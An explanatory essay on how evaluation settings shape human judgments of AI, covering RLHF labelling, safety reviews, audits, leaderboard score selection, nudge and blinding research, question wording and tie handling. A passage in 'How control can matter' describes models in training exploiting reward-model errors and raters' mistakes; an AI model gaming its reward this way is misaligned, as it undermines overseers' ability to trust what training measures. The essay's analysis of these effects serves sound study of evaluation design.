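# Who controls the setting in which humans evaluate AI, and why it matters

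## What an evaluation setting is and who decides its parts

AI developers, and the outsiders who check on them, depend heavily on human judgment. People compare chatbot answers, decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, and examine companies' claims about safety. They make each judgment in an evaluation setting, which is everything around the judgment except the thing being judged: the question, the answer scale, the selection, order and display of the material, the aids and time people get, and the terms on which they get access. Someone decides each of these parts, often the company whose system is being judged.

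Suppose a user asks a chatbot who won Euro 2024, the European men's football championship. One answer is that Spain won on 13 July in Munich, and another is that England won on 14 July in Berlin. Spain actually won on 14 July in Berlin, so the Spain answer contains two errors and the England answer only one. A rater (a person who labels, scores or compares AI outputs) who counts errors will pick the England answer, while one who thinks about what the user wanted to know will pick the Spain answer. The example comes from guidelines that the chipmaker NVIDIA gave its raters, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published in *HelpSteer3-Preference* along with some 40,000 comparisons. NVIDIA set a sensible rule in advance instead of leaving the choice to raters: the Spain answer ranks higher because the winner is the main thing the user asked for.

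NVIDIA and its contractors also decided much else before any rater opened a task. NVIDIA took the prompts from two public collections of chatbot conversations, removing unsafe material and then sampling by topic, complexity or language. Two different models from a group of 17 answered each prompt. In longer conversations, NVIDIA replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with newly generated ones before raters saw them. One answer had to come first on the page, but the average preference across the whole dataset is almost exactly zero, so neither position had a large overall advantage. Raters chose among six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or marked neither as valid. The scale had no tie, so a rater who found the answers equal had to lean slightly towards the shorter one. Raters could use a search engine but not another chatbot.

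Two data-labelling firms, Scale AI and Translated, recruited and paid the raters, who numbered more than 6,400. Scale AI varied pay with the project, the skill required and the local cost of living, while Translated committed to paying at least the local minimum wage. Data workers can have much less pay and time than such policies suggest. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by a union and an advocacy group, found a median wage of $15 an hour. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. A union survey of that size cannot represent the whole workforce, and it covers many kinds of data work, but it suggests that some ratings are limited by the time raters are given.

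NVIDIA also made decisions after the raters had submitted their judgments. It collected three to five judgments on each pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two grades apart. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 would be perfect) and attribute part of it to this filtering.

### Three uses of human judgment

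The Euro 2024 comparison is an example of preference labelling. It produces a preference label, a record that a rater judged one AI output better than another. Developers train models on thousands of these labels, each of which matters little on its own, and leaderboards use similar votes to rank models.

A safety review is a decision by people inside a developer, or engaged by one, on whether a model is safe enough to train further, deploy or use. A release can depend on only a handful of judgments. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher and therefore posed very little risk of automating research. Most of the company's tests of autonomy had become too easy for the model. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests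 advanced models, Anthropic therefore based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. METR recommended a different framing, a bigger sample and finer answer options. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer, 6% of the sample, as a negative one. These criticisms are about the setting and do not depend on how capable Opus 4.6 was.

An audit is an assessment of a model or its developer by an outside party. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors verify companies' safety and security claims using deep access to non-public information. The results of an audit increase or reduce trust among users, insurers, investors and governments who cannot check for themselves. At present, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of audits, usually through contracts that the public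 never sees.

### From a label to a trained model

Preference labels have the longest chain of consequences. The usual chain is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a model to produce outputs that people's recorded judgments favour. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Raters compare or rank outputs that a model has produced.
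2. Where several raters judged the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority.
3. The developer trains a reward model on the results. This is commonly a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it gives each output a single score.
4. The developer adjusts the original model by reinforcement learning, so that it becomes more likely to produce outputs with high scores.

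Getting from comparisons to scores takes a statistical model. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of answers A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, and roughly 73 raters in 100 should choose A. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same result, because only the difference matters. In training, the developer reverses this calculation, observing only the choices and searching for the rewards that would make them most probable.

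So a label doesn't record whether either answer was good. The winning answer about Euro 2024, for example, has the wrong date and the wrong city. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown. Whoever picks the pair therefore decides what the rater can express.

The formula also has no term for the order of the answers, the wording of the question or the time available. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes the standard assumption that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference in rewards. Under this assumption, the recorded choice depends on the outputs and not on how they are presented.

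Now suppose this is false. The rewards are still 2 and 1, but something in the display favours A by half a point. Raters now choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 0.82. A developer who fits the plain formula will estimate a gap of 1.5 and attribute the extra half point to the answer. Hiring more raters does not help, because they all see the same display, so the estimate only gets closer to 1.5 instead of the true gap of 1. If the advantage falls on answers at random, it mostly averages out over many pairs. If it is correlated with some property of the answers, such as their layout, the reward model learns to give higher scores for that property.

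The assumption does seem to fail, at least sometimes. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), changing the question shifted the preferences that participants recorded, though in simple simulated decision problems rather than comparisons of chatbot answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF may not capture genuine preferences. They grant that the assumption is reasonable where one answer is clearly better, but worry about judgments on values, where people often form a preference on the spot from whatever the context makes salient. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. That result concerns whose answers count, so it does not isolate the effect of a display. Lambert describes interface design as more art than science, because few people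 have studied how small changes to an interface alter what users do. Research on choice architecture, the way options and information are presented to people making a choice, has better estimates of how large such effects can be.

### Who decides what

Coyne sorts the design decisions in RLHF into the selection of raters, their instructions, the checks on their work and the way the developer combines their answers. Companies using RLHF have made these decisions differently, so their labels record different things. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That same year, Anthropic let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

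Whether a developer's control is a fault depends on the raters' role. On Coyne's account, OpenAI's raters were there to extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers had no time for, so OpenAI's control of the setting was not a fault. Anthropic's raters are better understood as independent witnesses to what is helpful or harmful, and their judgments become less informative the more the company steers them. Coyne also describes a role in which raters would have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose verdict the developer accepts. He objects to a company advertising independent judgment while keeping most of the control, because it then appears to hand over responsibility that it still holds.

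Developers rarely act alone. They agree the instructions with the labelling firm, and Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that outsiders normally never see them. The instructions can change what a label means. In 2024 Google defended new wording for Gemini's raters by saying that they should rate the parts of a prompt they understand. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, that could mean feedback on formatting from someone with no expertise in the subject. Such a rating might be useful, as long as nobody later treats it as a judgment of accuracy.

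The table lists each part of the setting and the parties who may control it. "Evaluator" means whoever is responsible for the judgment, whether that is the team running a rater study, a safety reviewer or an auditor. One company often fills several of these roles.

| Part of the setting | Who usually decides | Who else can shape it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, pairs or cases | Developer; on a leaderboard, the operator and the users who type the prompts | The evaluated model, which writes the outputs; an evaluator with enough access to draw its own sample |
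| Question and instructions | Developer together with the labelling firm; leaderboard operator; evaluator | Labelling firm, when it answers raters' queries |
| Answer scale | Developer, leaderboard operator or evaluator | Labelling firm, by training raters towards bold or cautious grades |
| Order and display | Whoever builds the interface: developer, labelling firm, leaderboard operator or evaluator | The evaluated model, through the length and formatting of its outputs |
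| Aids | Developer or evaluator | Labelling firm, which enforces any ban |
| Raters, time and pay | Labelling firm; in a staff survey, the developer | Developer, through its budget and the qualifications it demands |
| Filtering and counting of judgments | Developer or leaderboard operator | An evaluator who obtains the raw judgments |
| Access, scope, timing and publication | Developer, by contract with the auditor; leaderboard operator for published scores | Regulator, by setting standards for audits |

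The regulator's entry is the most tentative. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee auditors, with government approval of its standards. A regulator would then shape the terms of an audit but would not choose its questions or screens.

### How control can matter

A setting can distort judgments without anyone wanting it to. In NVIDIA's data, the raters whom Scale AI managed mostly gave firm verdicts, with peaks near "better" on each side of the scale, while the ratings from Translated's raters clustered around the middle. Nobody obviously gained from this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, explicitly or not, to judge more strongly, or that Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality. The two firms handled different prompts, so the data cannot separate these explanations. Sending both firms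 a shared batch of prompts would have helped considerably to explain the difference.

In other cases, a party uses its control to look better. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a prompt and vote between two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that its operators let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and withhold the scores they disliked. They identified 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Every measured score contains some luck, so the highest of many tends to overstate the model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they describe practice up to early 2025, but the mechanism does not depend on either fact. It works even if every vote is fair, because the advantage comes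 from choosing which scores to publish.

Training can also lead a model to exploit a distortion that nobody intended or even noticed. A ranking that overvalues tidy layout by half a point stays wrong by that amount, but a reward model with the same error rewards the model in training for producing more tidy layout, and reinforcement learning will push in that direction for as long as the reward keeps rising. Liu and colleagues describe the usual precaution, which is to penalise the model for moving far from where it started, partly because optimisation would otherwise find the weaknesses of an imperfect reward model. The penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't correct the reward model's error. Experiments on models that learn to exploit raters' mistakes provide evidence on how serious this problem gets.

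Most evaluations allow many defensible designs, and the party in charge determines which one people get and whether anyone else can try another. For a single judgment, though, only the design seems to matter. A rater who sees the same two answers on the same screen, with the same question and the same amount of time, should give the same verdict whoever designed the screen, and a good design from a company with a stake in the result is still a good design. The remaining question is when it matters who makes these decisions, and not only what they decide.

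## Estimating how much presentation can change a judgment

Much of the research on choice architecture tests nudges, which change how options are presented but leave every option available. An evaluation setting is a choice architecture too, so before hiring any raters, a designer can use experiments on voters, shoppers and patients to estimate roughly how much presentation might change the raters' judgments.

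### How an arrangement changes a choice

A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be an organ donor, 42% chose to be donors. When the default was to be one, 82% did. When people had to choose without a default, 79% did. Changing the default took one mouse click, so effort can't explain much of the gap. People may have read the default as a recommendation, or felt that leaving it meant giving something up. A rating form with a grade already filled in has a default, and so does a safety review in which the model is released unless someone objects.

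Order matters partly because people may stop looking at options once they find one that is good enough. California sets the order of candidates on its ballots by lottery. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, Ho and Imai (2008) used this lottery to measure the effect of being listed first. In general elections from 1978 to 2002, they detected no benefit for major-party candidates. In nonpartisan races, where ballots show no party labels, candidates listed first gained about three percentage points.

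The effect is much larger in search results. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims and colleagues found that students using Google clicked the top result 42% of the time and the second 8%. When the researchers secretly swapped the two, the students clicked the new top result 34% of the time and the one Google had ranked first only 12%. Google's first choice therefore did 30 percentage points better in the top position than in the second, but only 8 points better than the other result did in the top position. Some of this is sensible, because Google usually puts the better result first. A safety reviewer who gets a ranked list of a model's failures may trust the ranking in the same way, but with less reason.

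A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording or presentation while the facts stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked participants to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When other participants read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, only 22% chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so participants had little reason other than the wording to prefer one, which helps explain the 50-point difference.

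Even a trivial amount of extra effort can change what people do. Rozin and colleagues (2011), in *Nudge to Nobesity I*, moved foods at a cafeteria salad bar about ten inches further away, or replaced a spoon with tongs, and people took 8–16% less. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* describes an earlier review of healthy-eating studies in which easier access to food had a larger effect than nutrition labels or attractive graphics. Similarly, reviewers in a safety review might be less likely to read a full transcript if it takes three clicks to open and a summary is already on the screen.

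### The dispute over the average effect

These experiments are a poor guide to the typical case, because researchers choose situations where they expect an effect and journals prefer to publish studies that find one. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average of d = 0.43, meaning that nudges moved the outcome by 43% of a standard deviation on average. If outcomes follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who was nudged would score higher than a randomly chosen person who was not about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

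Mertens and colleagues acknowledged a moderate publication bias. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, replied that it was severe. Suppose, for example, that a nudge has a true effect of 0.1 and that many teams test it with 50 people in each group. The standard error of each estimate is about 0.2, so only estimates above roughly 0.39 count as statistically significant. If journals publish only those, every published estimate will be almost four times the true effect or more. Such bias leaves traces in the published results, where small studies report larger effects than big ones and suspiciously few results fall short of significance. Maier and colleagues averaged over several statistical models that use these traces to estimate what is missing. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, with a 95% credible interval from 0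 to 0.14. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, it was 0.11.

After the correction, the averages for nudges that provide information or assistance were 0.00 and 0.01, with evidence against any average effect. The designer of an evaluation mostly controls the structure of the decision. For nudges that change this structure, including defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12, but the interval ran from 0 to 0.43 and the evidence was inconclusive.

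The corrected average also depends on the correction method. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) puts it at about −0.01. *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026), which also allows for researchers who adjust their analyses until a result is significant, puts it at 0.17, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 earlier meta-analyses in which the average was 0.29 under one correction and practically zero under another.

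There is also a good argument against relying on the average effect. According to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, the two 2022 replies assumed that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, about half of all nudges should backfire, yet 91% of the observed effects are positive, so the models imply that many failures went unpublished. Those failures may exist, or most nudges may do almost nothing while a few do a lot, and we can't tell which from the data. Either way, the effects vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.5 in the models that Replication Index refitted. The pool even includes a cafeteria study in which people ate more when served larger portions, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular screen.

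DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided the problem of missing studies more directly by obtaining every trial run by two of the largest nudge units in the United States, which test nudges for government agencies. Across 126 trials with 23 million people, nudges raised take-up of the desired behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or about 5 points, to selective publication combined with small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves.

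The 1.4 points could be either too low or too high for a designer's purposes. It could be too low because DellaVigna and Linos left out changes of default, which may be among the strongest nudges. It could be too high because analysts may have tried several outcomes or adjustments before writing up each trial, and a complete list of trials doesn't show this. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found what they call suggestive evidence of selective reporting in the same trials. A fair starting guess is that an ordinary change of wording or layout moves behaviour by a point or two, and that effects of tens of points require a default, a trusted ranking or options that are nearly equal.

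### Assessors who know which treatment a patient had

Most nudge trials measure what people do, such as enrolling in a programme. Clinical trials are more like AI evaluation, because someone often has to judge whether a wound has healed or a patient functions better. Many trials use blinding, which means the evaluator isn't told facts that could bias the judgment, in this case which treatment the patient received.

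*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) analysed 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, in which blinded and unblinded assessors had judged the same outcome. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio in favour of the new treatment by 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%). Suppose half of the control patients fail to recover, and blinded assessors count 45% failures among the treated. With a 36% exaggeration, unblinded assessors would count about 34%, so the treatment would appear to reduce failures by about 16 percentage points instead of 5.

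In the typical trial, reclassifying just 3% of the patients would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78% of patients in the median trial, so raters can agree often and still produce a serious bias in the total if their disagreements mostly go in the same direction. In these trials they did, with unblinded assessors recording 35% fewer failures than blinded ones among treated patients but only 18% fewer in the control groups.

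Other researchers have found smaller effects or none. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials of similar treatments that did not, and found no average difference for subjective outcomes. The ratio was 1.01, where 1 means no exaggeration, compared with 0.64 in the 2012 study. But trials that differ in blinding also differ in other ways, which can hide a bias or create one. Most of those differences disappear when a blinded and an unblinded assessor judge the same patients. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) combined three reviews of such within-trial comparisons and found a ratio of 0.86. *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang,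 Parpia and colleagues, 2024) reported a ratio of 0.69 for subjective outcomes and rated the certainty of the evidence as high. The within-trial evidence deserves more weight, and it suggests an exaggeration of between 14% and 36%.

A developer's safety reviewers resemble the unblinded assessors, since they know whose model they are judging and usually hope for a particular result. *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* cites psychology experiments showing that an expectation can be enough to bias an observer, even one with little at stake.

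### Why people rarely notice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers at a stall judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The share of shoppers who chose each pair rose from left to right, from 12% to 17%, 31% and 40%. No one mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have affected their choice when the researchers suggested it.

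Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often lack access to the causes of their judgments and offer a plausible reason instead. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, doubt that the experiment proves this. Shoppers probably examined the stockings one at a time from left to right, asking whether each pair was at least as good as the last. Position would then affect the choice only through the order of comparison, and a shopper who credited the feel of the fabric would be partly right. On either account, asking raters whether an evaluation's layout influenced them will not reveal that it did. The effect in the stocking experiment appeared only when the researchers added up many choices between things they knew to be equal.

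Warning people may not help much either. Research summarised in *Emotion Beyond Bias* found that telling people about a nudge did not change how susceptible they were to it. Their susceptibility depended instead on whether the nudge favoured an option they already wanted.

### When to expect larger effects in AI evaluation

Presentation changes votes most when the answers are close in quality. In the Bradley-Terry model, a display that favours one answer by half a point on the log-odds scale raises its share of votes from 50% to 62% if the answers are equally good. If the favoured answer is already better by three points, its share rises only from 95% to 97%. Presentation should therefore matter more on a leaderboard of similar models, where most comparisons are close, than on a test with obvious failures.

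Unfamiliar material probably also enlarges the effects. Californian voters relied on ballot order when they had no party label, and a rater who cannot check a proof or a medical claim must also rely on something else. The evidence on vague criteria is weaker. In Hróbjartsson and colleagues' trials, the exaggeration was 45% for clearly subjective outcomes and 7% for moderately subjective ones, but the trend was not statistically significant, and Moustgaard and colleagues saw no clear pattern. *Emotion Beyond Bias* found nudges equally effective whether people decided automatically or deliberately, which is evidence against the idea that time pressure always makes people easier to steer. A short deadline has a simpler effect when the material is too long to finish, because the order then determines which parts the reviewer reads.

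The effect sizes transfer less well than these conditions do. Searchers can ignore the second result, but raters are told to read both answers, and NVIDIA's raters showed almost no average preference for either position. The effect in a pairwise comparison is therefore likely to be far smaller than the 30 points in the search experiment. But raters lack a protection that voters and diners have, a personal preference about the outcome. Influence on a rater is also recorded directly in the rating, whereas forgetfulness and paperwork can reduce the measured effect of a nudge to enrol in a programme.

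How much a shift matters depends on how the evaluator will use the judgments. A shift of two percentage points in a large set of preference labels may be harmless if it affects answers at random. In a survey of 16 people, such as the one behind Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, a question or layout that changed two answers would move the result by 12.5 points, and the sample would be too small to distinguish that shift from chance.

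## Writing the question and the answer scale

A designer has to decide what raters should judge before deciding how the screen will look. If the question is "Which answer do you prefer?", each rater has to decide what makes an answer better, whereas a more specific question lets the designer set that standard. The answer scale determines which replies raters can give, such as whether they can declare a tie.

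### What the question asks

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues released in 2025 and expanded in 2026, measured the effect of wording. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. The player loses one point per move, or two on brick, gains one for a coin, and loses one for a roadblock. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, and the researchers trained a reward model on their choices. Because the researchers had set the points, they could check whether a van that followed the learned rewards would drive well. The same check is impossible for chatbot answers because they have no known true score.

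There are at least two sensible ways to judge a path. Partial return is the number of points scored along it. Regret is the number of points the path gives up compared with the best possible play:

regret = best possible score from the start − (points on the path + best possible score from its end).

Suppose the van starts on plain road, five moves from the destination. On a direct path, it makes three moves towards the destination. On a coin path, it moves one cell away, picks up a coin in the next cell and then moves one cell back towards the destination.

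| Path | Points on the path | Best possible score from its end | Total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |
| Coin | −2 | 44 | 42 | 3 |

The coin path is better by one point of partial return, and the direct path is better by three points of regret. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 73% of raters who judge by partial return would therefore choose the coin path, and 95% of raters who judge by regret would choose the direct one.

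A developer who assumes the wrong rule can draw an absurd conclusion. Both paths have three moves, so their partial returns differ only by the coin. If raters choose the direct path because it wastes no time, but the developer assumes they were adding up points, the developer has to conclude that a coin has negative value.

In the wording experiment, three groups of nine people judged the same pairs, and only the question differed. People who were asked "Which path do you prefer?" chose the path with the higher partial return 55% of the time and the path with the lower regret 70% of the time, so their judgments were already closer to regret. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the match with partial return to 65%, a statistically significant change. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" left the match with regret almost unchanged at 69%. Both new questions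 led to reward models that produced near-optimal driving more often, although the researchers judged this by comparing curves, not by a statistical test.

Each group had only nine people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 33 of 60 participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, and they stopped at nine because they could not find a tenth suitable person for one group. They also treated several hundred labels as independent observations in their test, although each person supplied about a ninth of their group's labels. One or two unusual participants could explain much of a ten-point shift. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

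The 2026 version added a follow-up with ten people per group, in which tunnels sent the van to a random place, so a path could turn out well by luck. The researchers wrote "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people judge by where the van ended up, luck included. The question had the opposite effect, moving people significantly towards regret, which means judging the decision and ignoring the luck. The question about decision-making again had no significant effect. The researchers had chosen the wordings for the original experiment by a ranked vote among themselves. The follow-up suggests that a designer's intuition about a question is a poor substitute for testing it on raters.

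Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the two rules mostly coincide when a model gives a single answer, and they expect the difference to matter for longer tasks. Suppose an AI agent deletes files without a backup and happens to lose nothing important. A reviewer asked which agent got the better result might choose that agent, but a reviewer asked which agent made better decisions probably would not.

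### Scoring one output or comparing two

Many developers ask raters to compare outputs because they expect comparisons to be easier and more consistent than scores. Some evidence from outside AI supports this. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) cites studies in which teachers marked students' writing more consistently and accurately by comparing pieces, but notes a lack of systematic comparisons between the two methods for generated text.

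In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of answers. The results differed for about 59% of pairs, mostly because one method produced a tie and the other a preference. The two methods produced opposite preferences in only 14% of pairs. Raters comparing answers directly agreed with each other only 63% of the time, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people.

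*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) largely removed that problem by having the same 33 students score and compare the same 720 pairs at different times. The students' verdicts matched 60% of the time and were opposite 12% of the time, close to the earlier result. Some of these reversals may be inconsistency, since people can also contradict themselves when they repeat an identical task. Comparisons were no more reliable than scores, with agreement between students (weighted kappa) of 0.43 for comparisons and 0.48 for scores.

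The items the students disagreed about most also differed between the two methods, with an overlap of only about 25%. A developer that drops the pairs on which raters disagree most, as NVIDIA does, would therefore drop different pairs if it used a different answer format.

The format can also affect which model wins. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both using labels from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same language model. Human raters then judged the picks against answers from a reference model. When the raters made comparisons, selection by the comparison-trained reward model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over the language model's unselected answers, and selection by the score-trained one raised it by 5.3 points. When the raters gave scores, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.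 The 0.7-point difference under scoring is too small to call a reversal, but a company that trains on comparisons would have a reason to have its model evaluated by comparison too.

People may judge answers differently when comparing them than when scoring them separately, and one likely reason is that they notice different things. Bansal and colleagues describe a case in which people who compared two answers preferred the denser one because the other was dull, while people who scored the answers one at a time marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. Comparisons are also a poor fit for safety reviews, because the preferred answer may still be unacceptable.

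### Ties and "can't tell"

Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study in which people's answers on several political issues were close to random when researchers asked again months later. They also cite evidence that adding an "I don't know" option greatly changes the distribution of answers. Raters are probably most likely to answer without an opinion when they judge values, such as political neutrality.

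If the scale has no tie option, raters have to decide close cases by something other than preference. NVIDIA's rule of leaning towards the shorter answer is a reasonable tie-breaker, but a reward model trained on the labels can't distinguish it from a real preference for short answers.

If the scale includes a tie option, the evaluator must decide how to count ties. Suppose 100 people compare models A and B, and 42 choose A, 28 choose B and 30 call it a tie. A's win rate is 60% if the evaluator drops the ties, 57% if each tie counts as half a win, and 42% if each tie counts as zero wins. All three figures are correct, and a company could advertise any of them.

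Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found that ties are most common when two models are close, which is also when the choice between these figures is most likely to change the conclusion. Lee's rule of thumb is that a study needs about 2.63/δ² votes that aren't ties, where δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A win rate of 60% requires about 260 such votes, and a win rate of 55% requires about 1,050. If 30% of votes are ties, the 55% case requires about 1,500 votes in total.

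Leaderboards usually treat a tie as evidence that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) questioned this using three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, in which 30–40% of votes were ties. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, even though those votes included ties. Ties were about 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings made little difference. A tie can therefore reflect an easy question, such as one about the capital of France that both models can answer.

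A tie can also mean that both answers are bad, or that the rater lacks the knowledge to judge. A designer can easily separate these cases by offering "equally good", "equally bad" and "can't tell" as different options. "Can't tell" is especially useful in a safety review, where a high share of these answers suggests that the reviewers need more time, expertise or evidence. Researchers often discard ties and "can't tell" answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left every "can't tell" out of their analysis, and Bansal and colleagues removed ties before training on comparisons because their training method could not learn from them.

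### Several labels on one screen

Evaluators often want several labels for each output, such as whether it is hateful and whether it is merely offensive. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested whether the way these questions are presented on screen affects the answers. They randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a labeling task, all using the same 3,000 tweets, and collected three judgments per tweet in each version. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, and could look up the definitions at any time.

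| Version of the task | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

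The hate speech label was a quarter more common in the version where it was used most than in the single-screen version. These differences of around seven points are larger than the one or two points expected from trials of ordinary nudges, perhaps because the line between hateful and offensive is vague. A company reporting how often its chatbot produces hate speech could get a noticeably lower figure by putting both labels on one screen. Kern and colleagues suspect that this is already the most common design because it takes the fewest clicks.

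The experiment doesn't show why the single screen gave lower figures. People may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Seeing the labels together may also have made them think harder about the difference. Kern and colleagues wrote that they should have added a version with the options in reverse order. When people went through all the tweets twice, they applied each label less often if it came in the second pass, possibly from fatigue.

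The researchers then trained separate copies of BERT, an older language model, on the labels from each version. For offensive language, the copies trained on single-screen labels had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on offensive and on other tweets) of 77%, compared with 79–80% for the rest. That loss is small, but the models' predictions also differed. Agreement between the single-screen model and the others was 0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, while the other four agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90. The models for hate speech did not divide so clearly. No version was best overall, and there was no independent truth to test against, so the labels, which researchers reanalysed in 2026, show that the design matters but not which design is right.

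### Instructing and training raters

Definitions did not make the five versions agree, but without them, raters may interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each rater can be consistent, so asking the same person twice won't reveal the difference. The developer may then mistake a disagreement about the word for a disagreement about values. Some researchers deliberately accept this risk. Coyne quotes Anthropic's 2022 team as hoping that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth about as much as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

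Training can change judgments much more than rewording the question does. In another van experiment, which had 179 participants according to the 2025 preprint, the screen displayed each path's partial return or regret without telling people to use it. The match with partial return rose from 49% to 75%, and with regret from 56% to 76%. Real labelling projects can't display a true score, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also taught groups of ten people to calculate one of the two quantities and gave them feedback on practice pairs. The match with partial return rose from 54% to 75%, and with regret from 69% to 75%. All four changes were significant. The trained groups also got a different question, such as which path had the highest score so far, so the result combines the effects of training and wording.

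Trained raters were also more decisive. The untrained group answered "Can't tell" 27 times out of 500, compared with 3 times for the group taught partial return. But people followed that rule without being convinced by it. Their average agreement with it was 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), compared with 6.3 for people taught regret.

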